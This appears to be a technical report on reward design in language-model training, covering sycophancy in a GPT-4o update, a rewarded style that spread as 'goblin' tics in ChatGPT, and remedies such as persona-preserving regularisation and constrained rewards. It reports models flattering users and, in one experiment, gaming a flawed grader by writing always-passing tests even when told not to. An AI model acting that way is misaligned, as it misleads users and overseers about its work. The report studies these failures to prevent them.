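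A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward scores a candid reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while user ratings favour the flattering reply by 0.5. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the main reward has weight $1-w$, the flattering reply gets the higher total when

$$0.5w > 0.3(1-w),$$

that is, when $w$ exceeds 0.375. At a weight of 0.3 the candid reply still leads, but only by 0.06. A second change that favours flattery by 0.1 would then reverse the order, even though neither change would have done so alone. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not publish its weights or any experiment that removed one change at a time. Its explanation is a plausible assessment by the people with access to the details, rather than a controlled result.

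The update also changed how the model used memories of past conversations. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Later evidence suggests that information about the user can affect sycophancy more than a rubric does. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user before each test message and found that inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models, with no additional training. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

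Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was a weak check on the new reward because OpenAI judged the results partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to training. If people tend to rate flattering replies highly, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the trial. The experts' impressions did not depend on those ratings, so they could reveal something the ratings missed.

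GPT-4o was not trained on warmth alone, so the episode is not a clean example of single-attribute training. OpenAI's explanation fits the earlier case of a mixed reward with the wrong weights. OpenAI's later Nerdy personality caused a different problem when its rewarded style spread to other conversations.

### Whether warmth and agreement have to go together

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are over-represented among the starting model's high-reward replies. The covariance argument separately leads to the same condition. Warm replies that correct the user can remove this association between high reward and sycophancy, provided that the model sometimes writes them and the scorer doesn't lower their warmth score because of the correction.

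People tend to prefer agreeable replies, but less than is often assumed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared preferred and rejected replies in three large datasets. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two chatbots' replies, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 28.4% of pairs, less agreeable in 19.8% and equally agreeable in the rest. In Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Part of the preference was reasonable, because people liked agreement with true claims.

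The datasets differed most where agreement was inappropriate. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. A reward model trained on Chatbot Arena could therefore learn to score agreement highly, while one trained on Community Alignment would be less likely to. How developers collect preferences, and from whom, affects whether a warmer model is also more agreeable.

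Much of a model's sycophancy may already exist before a developer adds a warmth reward. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open model families. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. After supervised fine-tuning, which came earlier, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training.

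Their results also show that different kinds of sycophancy can move in opposite directions. During supervised fine-tuning, the models' scores rose by 27 to 35 points on a test of social sycophancy, which includes validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct guidance and accepting the user's framing. Over the same stage, the rate at which they abandoned a correct answer when the user objected fell by 8 to 18 points. These comparisons are rough because models often write incoherent replies before fine-tuning, and the researchers had to filter those out.

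Current models can also become too cold when told to put accuracy first. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on conversations that called for either disagreement or support. With an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic but seldom cold. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it significantly increased failures to offer warranted support in seven. About half of the new failures were severe.

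A developer who responds to a sycophantic model by rewarding bluntness may replace one fault with another. A baker who has ruined a loaf, for example, needs to hear both that the result is disappointing and that a hotter oven will make the next loaf worse. A judge that scores sympathy and correction separately can reward both, and one of the methods described later divides sycophancy into several rewards for a similar reason.

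## How a rewarded style spreads to other conversations

A developer may want a style only in some conversations, for example when the user has chosen it from a menu. OpenAI offered ChatGPT users several personalities, including one called "Nerdy", and rewarded its models for the Nerdy style during training. The reward encouraged an odd verbal habit, which spread to conversations with users who had not chosen that personality.

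### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced the habit. When a user chose the Nerdy personality, ChatGPT received a system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation) telling it to be playful and to use playful language to undercut pretension. During reinforcement learning, a separate reward favoured replies in this style.

The first signs came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked OpenAI to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not look alarming at the time, and MyJoyOnline points out that such words may still appear in only a small share of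 responses.

After GPT-5.4 came out, users and staff noticed a bigger increase in mentions of "goblin". OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of these mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The Nerdy prompt asked for playful language, which explained some of this, but a third of the mentions came from conversations without that prompt.

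OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward stood out because it tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Comparing outputs for the same task was the right check because a method such as GRPO reinforces the higher-scoring replies to each prompt. The reward apparently counted creature words as a sign of playfulness, much as a warmth judge might count exclamation marks as a sign of warmth.

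To find out why goblins also appeared in other conversations, OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. Since the reward applied only with the prompt, OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably spread to conversations without it. The timing supports this, but OpenAI did not report a training run without the Nerdy reward, which would have been a more direct test.

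### How reused replies kept the habit going

A rewarded style can also spread through training data. Developers often use one model's replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning of a later version. If a reward has made mentions of goblins more common in those replies, the later model learns the habit from them, even where no reward applies. Developers may then use its replies to train the next version.

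Such a loop can start from a rate that seems harmless. The use of "goblin" rose by 175% with GPT-5.1, to 2.75 times its previous rate. If the rate rose by the same factor with each of three successive models, it would end up about 21 times as high.

OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

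OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of creatures fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also removed the reward signal that favoured creature words and filtered training data that contained them. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI used Codex's instructions to tell GPT-5.5 not to mention such creatures.

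OpenAI could find this habit with a text search. *The goblins are the paperclips* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most habits that spread beyond their training conditions will be harder to notice, such as a change in formatting or in how a model frames an ambiguous question. A search for one noun would not find a tendency to flatter, for instance. The post's guess that many more habits spread this way than are known is plausible but untested.

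### Why a stray goblin makes a reply less relevant

Goblin metaphors may suit a user who has asked for odd metaphors by choosing a playful, nerdy personality, but they are out of place when a user wants help with slides. TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026) describes a long conversation about a presentation in which ChatGPT began adding goblins. One line was "The shiny box is doing goblin math behind a receptionist voice." Others were easier to follow but still unrelated to the subject, such as one that called file conversion a tidy little goblin in a necktie.

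The word can also replace information. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT wouldn’t stop talking about ‘goblins’* describes replies that used "goblin" in place of the usual "bug" or "issue". A programmer who reads about a "performance goblin" still has to work out what is slowing the program down.

As a remedy, OpenAI instructed Codex not to mention the creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

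The loss of quality in any one reply is usually small. The presentation advice may have been sound apart from its mentions of goblins, and a yes-or-no judge of coherence would probably pass it. OpenAI published how often the words appeared but not ratings of the replies, so nobody outside the company can say how much overall quality fell.

### Why a reward for one prompt can affect others

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty predicts that a rewarded style won't spread to other conversations. It applies separately to each conversation $x$, which includes the system prompt. If a reward is given only with the Nerdy prompt, all replies without that prompt score the same, so they keep their reference-model probabilities.

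Training can't adjust a real network's behavior in each conversation separately, because the network uses the same parameters for all of them. Suppose the log-odds that a reply mentions a goblin are the sum of a part that depends on the system prompt and a part common to every conversation. If training raises the common part by $\log 3$, the odds triple everywhere. With invented starting rates of 2% for Nerdy conversations and 0.02% for others, the new rates would be about 5.8% and 0.06%. Both have roughly tripled, which is the pattern OpenAI observed. If training had changed only the part that depends on the Nerdy prompt, the second rate would have stayed at 0.02%.

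How far a rewarded style spreads may depend on the prompt used in training. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that a language model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it adopts without special instructions, and that this persona also influences its behaviour when a prompt gives it another role. If so, training should change behaviour in many contexts when the prompt elicits something close to the default persona, and in fewer when it elicits a very different one.

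### Which prompts confine a habit

To test this, Zhao and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to teach two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with a user's arithmetic, and writing code that passes only the visible tests. They fine-tuned each of the two models separately for every pairing of a behaviour with one of 15 system prompts, producing 120 models. In one goblin example, the user asks the time in Perth, and the reply brings up the ancient wisdom of goblins.

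They then tested each model under its training prompt and under others, leaving out prompts that asked for the behaviour. The narrowness of a habit is

$$\Delta = B_{\text{train}} - \bar{B}_{\text{other}},$$

where $B_{\text{train}}$ is how often the behaviour appears with the training prompt and $\bar{B}_{\text{other}}$ is the average over the other prompts. In a later test on a wider set of prompts, Qwen had learned the goblin habit under "You are a helpful assistant." It mentioned goblins in 56.0% of replies with that prompt and 39.4% with others, a narrowness of only 16.6 points. (For brief reasoning, the researchers used the relative difference in length instead.)

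The other measure was how far each prompt's persona lay from the default before any of this training. The researchers gave the model 10,000 passages of web text after a prompt $s$ and averaged its internal activations at the last input token. They did the same with no system message, written $s_0$ here. If $\mu_\ell(s)$ is the average at layer $\ell$, the distance is

$$d(s) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \big[1 - \cos(\mu_\ell(s), \mu_\ell(s_0))\big],$$

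where $\mathcal{L}$ is a band of middle layers. A distance of zero means that the two averages point in the same direction at every layer in the band.

Habits learned under more distant prompts were generally narrower. The correlation between distance and narrowness averaged 0.72 across the four behaviours for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. The correlation varied between behaviours, and the researchers recommend using distance only to rank training prompts by how far a habit is likely to spread, not to predict the amount of spread.

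To locate the habits inside Qwen, the researchers also replaced some of a trained model's activations with those of the original model and measured how much of the habit disappeared. Narrow habits depended more on activations at the system prompt, while broad ones depended more on activations at the tokens that open the assistant's turn, which are the same in every conversation. This fits the idea of a shared part and a prompt-specific part.

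A simpler explanation may be that an unusual prompt confines a habit just because it is easy to recognise. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) finds that a fixed prompt during training can keep a learned trait tied to that prompt, even if the prompt is arbitrary. But another experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that being easy to recognise is not enough. They trained Llama to give risky financial advice and tested whether it also gave harmful answers to general questions. The harmful answers had a narrowness of 8.2 points when the training prompt was a meaningless session number. The narrowness was 39.3 when the prompt, also unusual, described a distinct persona, a homunculus (an artificial being made by alchemy).

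Similarity between a model's activations may also help predict which prompts bring a suppressed habit back. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen2.5 models to write in capitals under a prompt that asked for capitals, then tried other prompts. The habit returned more often with prompts that produced activations like those in training, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.92 for the two model sizes. Similarity between the texts of the prompts did not help predict this. Testing only prompts worded like the training prompt could therefore miss others that bring the habit back, although these results don't prove that similar activations cause its return.

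### How earlier training widens the spread

Companies train a model in several stages, so Zhao and colleagues also tested whether an earlier stage affects how far a later habit spreads. In the first stage, they used no system prompt and taught a model to mention goblins. In the second, they continued this training under a different prompt. The table gives the percentage of replies that mention goblins, averaged over three second-stage prompts.

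| Training | With the second-stage prompt | With other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 40.2 | 46.4 |
| Second stage only | 63.8 | 0.4 |
| Both stages | 72.8 | 68.0 |

Narrowness fell from about 63 points to 5, but that comparison exaggerates the effect because the first stage had already taught the model to mention goblins everywhere. The change during the second stage is more informative. With other prompts, the second stage alone left the rate of goblin mentions at 0.4%, but after the first stage, the same training raised it by 21.6 points, from 46.4% to 68.0%.

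The effect also appeared when the two stages taught different behaviours, a setup that avoids this problem. After a first stage of goblin training with no system prompt, the narrowness of agreement with wrong arithmetic fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points. The first stage had also moved the later prompts' internal averages closer to the default.

To change that distance on purpose, the researchers gave a model the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, "You are an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human", and trained it to reproduce its own default replies to 8,000 web texts. They then taught it the behaviours as before. The distance fell from 0.0221 to 0.0014. The narrowness of sycophancy fell from 26.0 to 5.6 and that of cheating on code from 18.5 to about zero, but that of the goblin habit fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. Similar training with two unrelated personas left the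 distance almost unchanged and lowered the narrowness of sycophancy only to 16.9, so extra training alone explains some of the drop for sycophancy but not all.

### How far this explains OpenAI's goblins

The last result seems hard to explain with a simple application of the theory. The goblin habit did not spread widely under the first line of the prompt OpenAI used, even after the researchers brought that prompt's persona close to the default.

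But the researchers measured narrowness as a difference in percentage points, while OpenAI reported proportional increases. In the second-stage-only runs, goblins appeared about 160 times as often with the training prompt as with other prompts (63.8% against 0.4%). In ChatGPT, responses with the Nerdy personality averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses. By the researchers' measure, ChatGPT's habit might also have counted as fairly narrow while it was spreading. A rate of 0.4% is one reply in 250, which many users of a popular chatbot would notice.

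The two-stage result could plausibly explain the increase in GPT-5.5. If earlier models' replies put goblins into general training data, supervised fine-tuning on that data would resemble the first stage, and the effects of later rewards for the Nerdy style could then have spread more widely. But goblins in the general data could also have caused the increase on their own, without a shared persona. OpenAI's evidence isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

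The training also differed, because the goblin runs used supervised fine-tuning on examples that all contained the word, whereas OpenAI's reward only tended to favour it. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) finds that training on one trait changes others, and that these side effects differ systematically between supervised fine-tuning and GRPO. The paper studies spread between traits rather than between prompts, but its finding is a reason not to assume that a rewarded style will spread as far as one learned from examples.

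### Keeping the default replies unchanged

An instruction such as the one OpenAI gave Codex can reduce a habit without removing it. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen to accept every harmful request when it had no system prompt. With a system prompt to refuse such requests, the trained model still accepted 26.2% of them, while the original model accepted none.

They therefore tried to prevent the spread during training. Their method, persona-preserving regularisation (PPR), trains the model under one prompt and penalises changes to its replies without that prompt. For reinforcement learning, the loss is

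$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta; s_{\text{train}}) + w\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_0, x))\big].$$

The first term trains the policy under the prompt $s_{\text{train}}$. The second, weighted by $w$, compares the policy's default replies with the reference model's. An ordinary KL penalty instead restrains the policy in the conversations where it is supposed to learn.

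For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers reversed the order of the two models in the KL divergence. They trained both models to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." and tested them on prompts not used in training. Without PPR, Qwen mentioned goblins in 39.4% of replies to the new prompts and Llama in 50.5%. With PPR, the rates fell to 4.5% and 6.1%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly. Mixing some of the original model's default replies into the training data worked about as well and may be easier for developers.

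The reinforcement learning test involved coding rather than style. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems with a flawed grader, which let a solution earn full reward by defining its own test that always passed. The table gives the range across four test prompts.

| Training | Cheating | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 37.3–43.3% |
| GRPO | 41.8–54.7% | 43.3–45.4% |
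| GRPO with ordinary KL penalty | 0% | 38.9–42.0% |
| GRPO with inoculation prompt | 23.3–45.1% | 37.8–40.0% |
| GRPO with PPR | 0–0.2% | 42.7–45.1% |

One of the four prompts forbade cheating, but the model trained with plain GRPO still cheated in 53.6% of its answers to that prompt. The ordinary penalty also prevented cheating, so PPR's advantage is that the model kept more of its accuracy gain. That advantage was three to five points, but results for a single method varied by up to about six points between runs.

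The inoculation prompt described the flaw and encouraged the model to exploit it during training. This was meant to tie the cheating to that prompt, but here it mostly failed. The method may work better in other set-ups. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated nearly every time with such a prompt and almost never once the researchers removed it.

PPR stopped the cheating even under the training prompt. The researchers suspect that it kept the policy from trying the trick often enough for the reward to reinforce it. Suppressing cheating under that prompt is desirable, but a designer who rewards playfulness under a Nerdy prompt wants the model to stay playful there. The goblin runs suggest that this is possible when the model learns a style from examples, but nobody has yet shown it for a style learned through reward.

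The method also preserves whatever habits the reference model already has. If supervised fine-tuning has taught a model to mention goblins in ordinary conversations, as GPT-5.5's data may have done, PPR would penalise it for stopping. The developer would have to clean the data first.

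## Methods for keeping relevance while raising the score

A developer who wants a more cheerful chatbot that still answers questions can add relevance to the reward, limit how strongly training optimizes for cheerfulness, or improve the scorer. This report has already described some remedies, including Dynalize's evolving penalties, a likelihood loss on real replies, and PPR, which protects a model's default replies. Researchers developed most of the other methods for general preference rewards, where the main problem is errors in the score. Besides any errors, a style score doesn't measure relevance, and correcting the errors may not fix that.

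### A weighted sum of rewards

The simplest way to put relevance back is to score it and add it to the style score $r$:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) + w\,q(x,y),$$

where $q$ is the relevance score and $w$ its weight. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), an overview of training methods, notes that developers have to tune such weights by hand and that the parts of the sum may push the policy in conflicting directions.

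With GRPO, the weight a developer sets may also differ from the weight applied in training. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that the reward that varies most within a group of replies has the most influence on the advantage. Suppose the standard deviation within a group is 0.3 for warmth scores and 0.05 for relevance scores, and the two are uncorrelated. With equal weights, their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.304. A reply one standard deviation above average in warmth gains 0.99 in advantage, while a reply one standard deviation above average in relevance gains only 0.16.

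The repair is to normalise each reward within the group before adding. *What to Edit Next* (2026) does this for a system that suggests follow-up requests in conversations about image editing. The policy writes eight sets of suggestions for each conversation, and five rewards, including length and diversity, go into the advantage of set $i$:

$$A_i = \text{Standardize}\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\,\frac{r_i^k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k + \epsilon}\right).$$

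Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of reward $k$ over the eight sets, $\lambda_k$ is its weight, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The last step rescales the result across the batch.

If eight replies are almost equally relevant, normalising their relevance scores magnifies differences that may be only noise in the judge's scoring. If the scores are exactly equal, they contribute nothing, as with any tie in GRPO.

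### Sycophancy as several rewards

A weighted sum can also include separate terms for different parts of one fault. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) argue that a single score does not distinguish between two kinds of sycophancy. A model may abandon a correct answer because the user claims authority, or it may ignore the evidence it has been given.

They built 800 groups of training examples. Each had a question, two passages of evidence that supported opposite answers, and three levels of pressure from a user who always asserted the same opinion. A natural language inference model, like the persona scorers described earlier, compared each reply with what the model had written from the same evidence without pressure. For factual questions, the GRPO reward was

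$$R = w_1R_p + w_2R_c + w_3R_{pos} + w_4R_q - w_5R_g.$$

- $R_p$ rewards replies that do not contradict the unpressured reply.
- $R_c$ rewards replies that follow from it.
- $R_{pos}$ applies when the evidence contradicts the user, and rewards taking the side of the evidence.
- $R_q$ rewards correct answers in mathematics and physics.
- $R_g$ penalises hedging and agreement with the user's opinion.

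After training, Llama-3.1-8B's sycophancy rate on SycophancyEval, an existing test, fell from 71.5% to 55.0% when the user suggested a wrong answer. Four other models improved by similar amounts, although the training had not included this form of pressure.

The researchers also removed one reward term at a time. Without $R_g$, a score for empty agreement rose from 0 to 0.287, while the other scores barely changed. Without $R_p$, the measured effect of pressure rose from 0.031 to 0.155. The same inference model produced both these scores and the reward, so they are weaker evidence than the SycophancyEval results. Still, they suggest that when the reward omits a quality, the remaining terms do little to preserve it.

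An early version of the training collapsed, and by step 400 the average reply had shrunk to fewer than 60 tokens, mostly hedging. Fine-tuning first on unpressured replies and using a fairly strong KL penalty ($\beta = 0.2$) prevented this.

Splitting a fault into parts helps only with the parts that are rewarded. The final models were no better at challenging a user's framing or moral position. They also showed no gain when users expressed emotional investment in an opinion, which would happen often with a warm companion chatbot.

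### How a fixed weight can fail

The customer with the broken lamp shows why the weight is hard to choose. With $w = 0.3$, the four possible replies earn these totals:

| Reply | Cheerfulness | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.41 |
| Friendly | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.87 |
| Breezy | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| Gleeful | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The reward includes relevance, yet the reply with no relevance earns the most. The friendly reply overtakes it only when $w$ exceeds 0.44.

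Whether this does any harm depends on the KL penalty. At $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy has a mean relevance of 0.81, because the reference model very rarely gives the gleeful reply. With the same weight and $\beta = 0.02$, mean relevance is 0.34. Since longer training acts like a weaker penalty, a weight that works for a short run may fail in a longer one.

A constraint avoids the need to choose the weight in advance. The developer instead sets a minimum $\tau$ for mean relevance and maximises style subject to it:

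$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[q] \ge \tau.$$

The usual way to solve this turns the minimum into a penalty with its own weight, $\mu$, called a multiplier:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\mu \ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \mu\,(\mathbb{E}_\pi[q] - \tau).$$

After each batch, the trainer replaces the multiplier $\mu$ with $\max(0,\ \mu + \eta(\tau - \bar q))$, where $\tau$ is the minimum relevance, $\bar q$ is the batch's mean relevance and $\eta$ is a step size. If $\tau$ is 0.8, $\bar q$ is 0.34 and $\eta$ is 0.1, a multiplier of 0.3 rises to 0.346. It keeps rising until relevance reaches the minimum, and falls when relevance is above it.

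The table shows the best policies in the refund example, with the KL penalty included in every row. The last row uses a stricter rule, which gives a reply its cheerfulness score if the reply's own relevance is at least 0.5 and zero otherwise.

| Reward | $\beta$ | Mean cheerfulness | Mean relevance | Probability of gleeful reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerfulness + 0.3 × relevance | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.03 |
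| Cheerfulness + 0.3 × relevance | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Cheerfulness, mean relevance at least 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Cheerfulness, each reply's relevance at least 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

To meet the minimum at $\beta = 0.02$, the multiplier must settle at about 0.37. But the minimum applies to the average, so good replies can compensate for empty ones. As the KL penalty becomes very weak, the policy approaches a mixture of eight friendly replies to every gleeful one, which still averages 0.8. In practice, a policy could likewise do poorly in difficult conversations and make up for it in easy ones. Only the rule for individual replies removes the gleeful reply.

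A minimum relevance score and a weighted sum both depend on how accurately the judge measures relevance. A policy that learned to echo the user's question might get a high relevance score from a crude judge without answering. A minimum has one advantage over a weighted sum, because the policy gains less from exploiting the judge once relevance is comfortably above the minimum.

### Finding where a reward stops helping

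*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh et al., 2024) used constraints to keep each part of a combined reward from rising too far. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched the real reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as informing or asking. To measure quality, the researchers averaged several other automatic measures of wording and diversity.

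One study first trained policies on each of two rewards separately, without a KL penalty, and plotted quality against the reward. In both cases, quality rose and then fell as the reward increased. The reward level at which quality peaked is called the proxy point.

The two rewards were correlated, so raising one affected the other, and the separate peaks were poor targets for training on both. The researchers therefore fitted a surface that predicted quality from the two rewards together and took its highest point. Their best method then kept the policy as close as possible to the reference model while holding each reward $r_i$ at its proxy point $\theta_i$:

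$$\min_\pi\ D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i] = \theta_i \ \text{ for each } i.$$

This method gave higher quality than PPO with fixed weights, although each method had ten preliminary runs for tuning. It was also more stable when training lasted three times as long. Setting the targets 10% too high or too low reduced the final quality, so a developer must locate the proxy points fairly precisely.

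For a cheerful chatbot, an equality constraint could hold cheerfulness at the level people like best while a minimum protects relevance. That would deal with both gushing and omission. However, finding the proxy point requires measuring quality. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the number of runs by adjusting the targets during a single run, but they still had to measure quality occasionally. Their quality measure was also automatic, and both rewards compared the reply with a real one, which a judge of cheerfulness does not do.

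The multipliers can become unstable, so the researchers kept them within a fixed range. One variant, which maximised the rewards while capping them at the same levels, did worse than the other constrained methods. The researchers attribute this to instability from the conflicting aims.

Recent dialogue systems also adjust weights during training. *One Model, Multiple Goals* (2026), on e-commerce dialogue, ranks the rewards by gradient strength and sets their weights from the ranks. This can stop one reward from dominating, but it doesn't guarantee any particular level of relevance. *What to Edit Next* adjusts its weight on diversity using the fraction of suggestion sets that fall below a minimum, which is closer to a constraint.

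### A stronger penalty or an earlier stop

Raising $\beta$ protects relevance only to the extent that the reference model's replies are relevant, and it also limits how far replies shift toward the target style, as the refund example showed.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect with a general preference reward. Raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 in PPO training of Gemma2-2B, a small open model, lowered the reward but improved human preference as estimated by another language model.

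For early stopping, Fu and colleagues suggest ending training when the reward curve levels off, because under their method the policy was still winning most comparisons at that point. For a style score, measuring relevance at each checkpoint is safer, because the reward may level off too late. In the refund example, mean cheerfulness starts to level off as it nears its maximum of 1, by which time the model mostly gives the gleeful reply.

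A single stopping point for training may not suit every part of a combined reward, because, as Moskovitz and colleagues point out, different components stop being useful at different times. Stopping early also can't produce the cheerful and useful replies that the model might have learned later in the run with a better reward.

### Rewards that level off

Instead of stopping the run, a developer can make further gains in the score worth less. Fu and colleagues propose Preference as Reward, or PAR, which compares a reply with one from the reference model:

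$$r_{\text{PAR}}(x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

This formula is nearly the same as the one in *Echo-N1*, but it uses a reply from the reference model instead of a fixed good answer. The two scores are usually close at the start of training, so the reward is near 0.5, where the curve is steepest.

The researchers tested PAR against seven other methods by training Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through the training data. One of these, WARM, averages the parameters of several reward models. DeepSeek-V3 then compared each policy's replies with those of the model before reinforcement learning. The table gives length-adjusted win rates for most of the methods.

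| Reward used in training | Win rate | Reply length (starting model = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| Clipped around its running average | 0.0% | 3.4 |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 4.1 |
| WARM | 60.7% | 1.2 |
| Rescaled between running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1.3 |

ODIN's result fits the earlier suspicion that a bias towards long replies to the same prompt can remain after correction. Clipping probably failed because its limits moved with the average score, so the upper limit rose as the policy's scores rose. A low, fixed upper limit did help in a separate test.

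In a small human check of PAR on another dataset, two of the researchers judged 200 comparisons between its replies and the starting model's, taken from checkpoints throughout training. They preferred PAR's replies in 70.0% and 71.5% of the comparisons, and a language model judge gave a similar figure of 68.5%.

PAR mainly prevented a collapse. It barely improved the best checkpoint of a run, so a developer who could identify that checkpoint would gain less from PAR. It also helped less under GRPO than under PPO. The researchers attribute this to the extra model that PPO trains to predict rewards, which becomes unstable when rewards are very large. GRPO has no such model.

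With a pass-or-fail reward, a reply gains nothing by exceeding the pass mark. Suppose each reply to the lamp customer earns 1 if its cheerfulness reaches the mark and 0 otherwise. Under a very light KL penalty, the ideal policy gives only passing replies, in the same proportions relative to one another as in the reference model.

| Pass mark | Replies that pass | Mean cheerfulness | Mean relevance |
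|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Friendly, breezy, gleeful | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | Breezy, gleeful | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | Gleeful | 1.00 | 0 |

With a pass mark of 0.5, relevance is higher than it was at any value of $\beta$ when the reward was the raw cheerfulness score. The reward still doesn't measure relevance. Relevance improves because most of the reference model's moderately cheerful replies happen to be useful, and because the gleeful reply gets no extra reward. This advantage disappears with a higher pass mark. A real network may also drift among passing replies in ways that the ideal policy does not.

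Pass-or-fail rewards also discard differences that may matter. A slightly cool reply and an insult would both earn 0, so training would not favor the cool reply over the insult.

### Rare errors that a KL penalty cannot control

A limit on the reward has another benefit, which becomes clear when scores have no upper limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study rewards with heavy-tailed errors, where extremely large errors are rare but not rare enough. A reward $X$ has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

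$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0.$$

They prove that if the reference model's rewards have such a tail, some policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. To build it, they choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of replies that score above $t$ to $c/t$. These replies add at least about $c$ to the average reward, while the KL divergence is roughly

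$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(X > t)}.$$

Suppose the probability of a reward above $t$ is $t^{-3}$. With $c = 10$ and $t$ = 1,000,000, the policy gives an extreme reply once in 100,000 conversations. Rewards above $t$ average $1.5t$, so the policy's average reward rises by about 15, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. The other 99,999 replies are no better than before, so if the extreme scores are all errors, quality barely improves despite the higher reward. The researchers call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the rule that a measure becomes unreliable once it is a target.

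With a lighter tail, the same construction requires a large KL divergence. If the probability of a reward above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, raising the average reward by about 10 takes a KL divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors and the true quality both have light tails, the errors are independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then the best policy's quality grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero.

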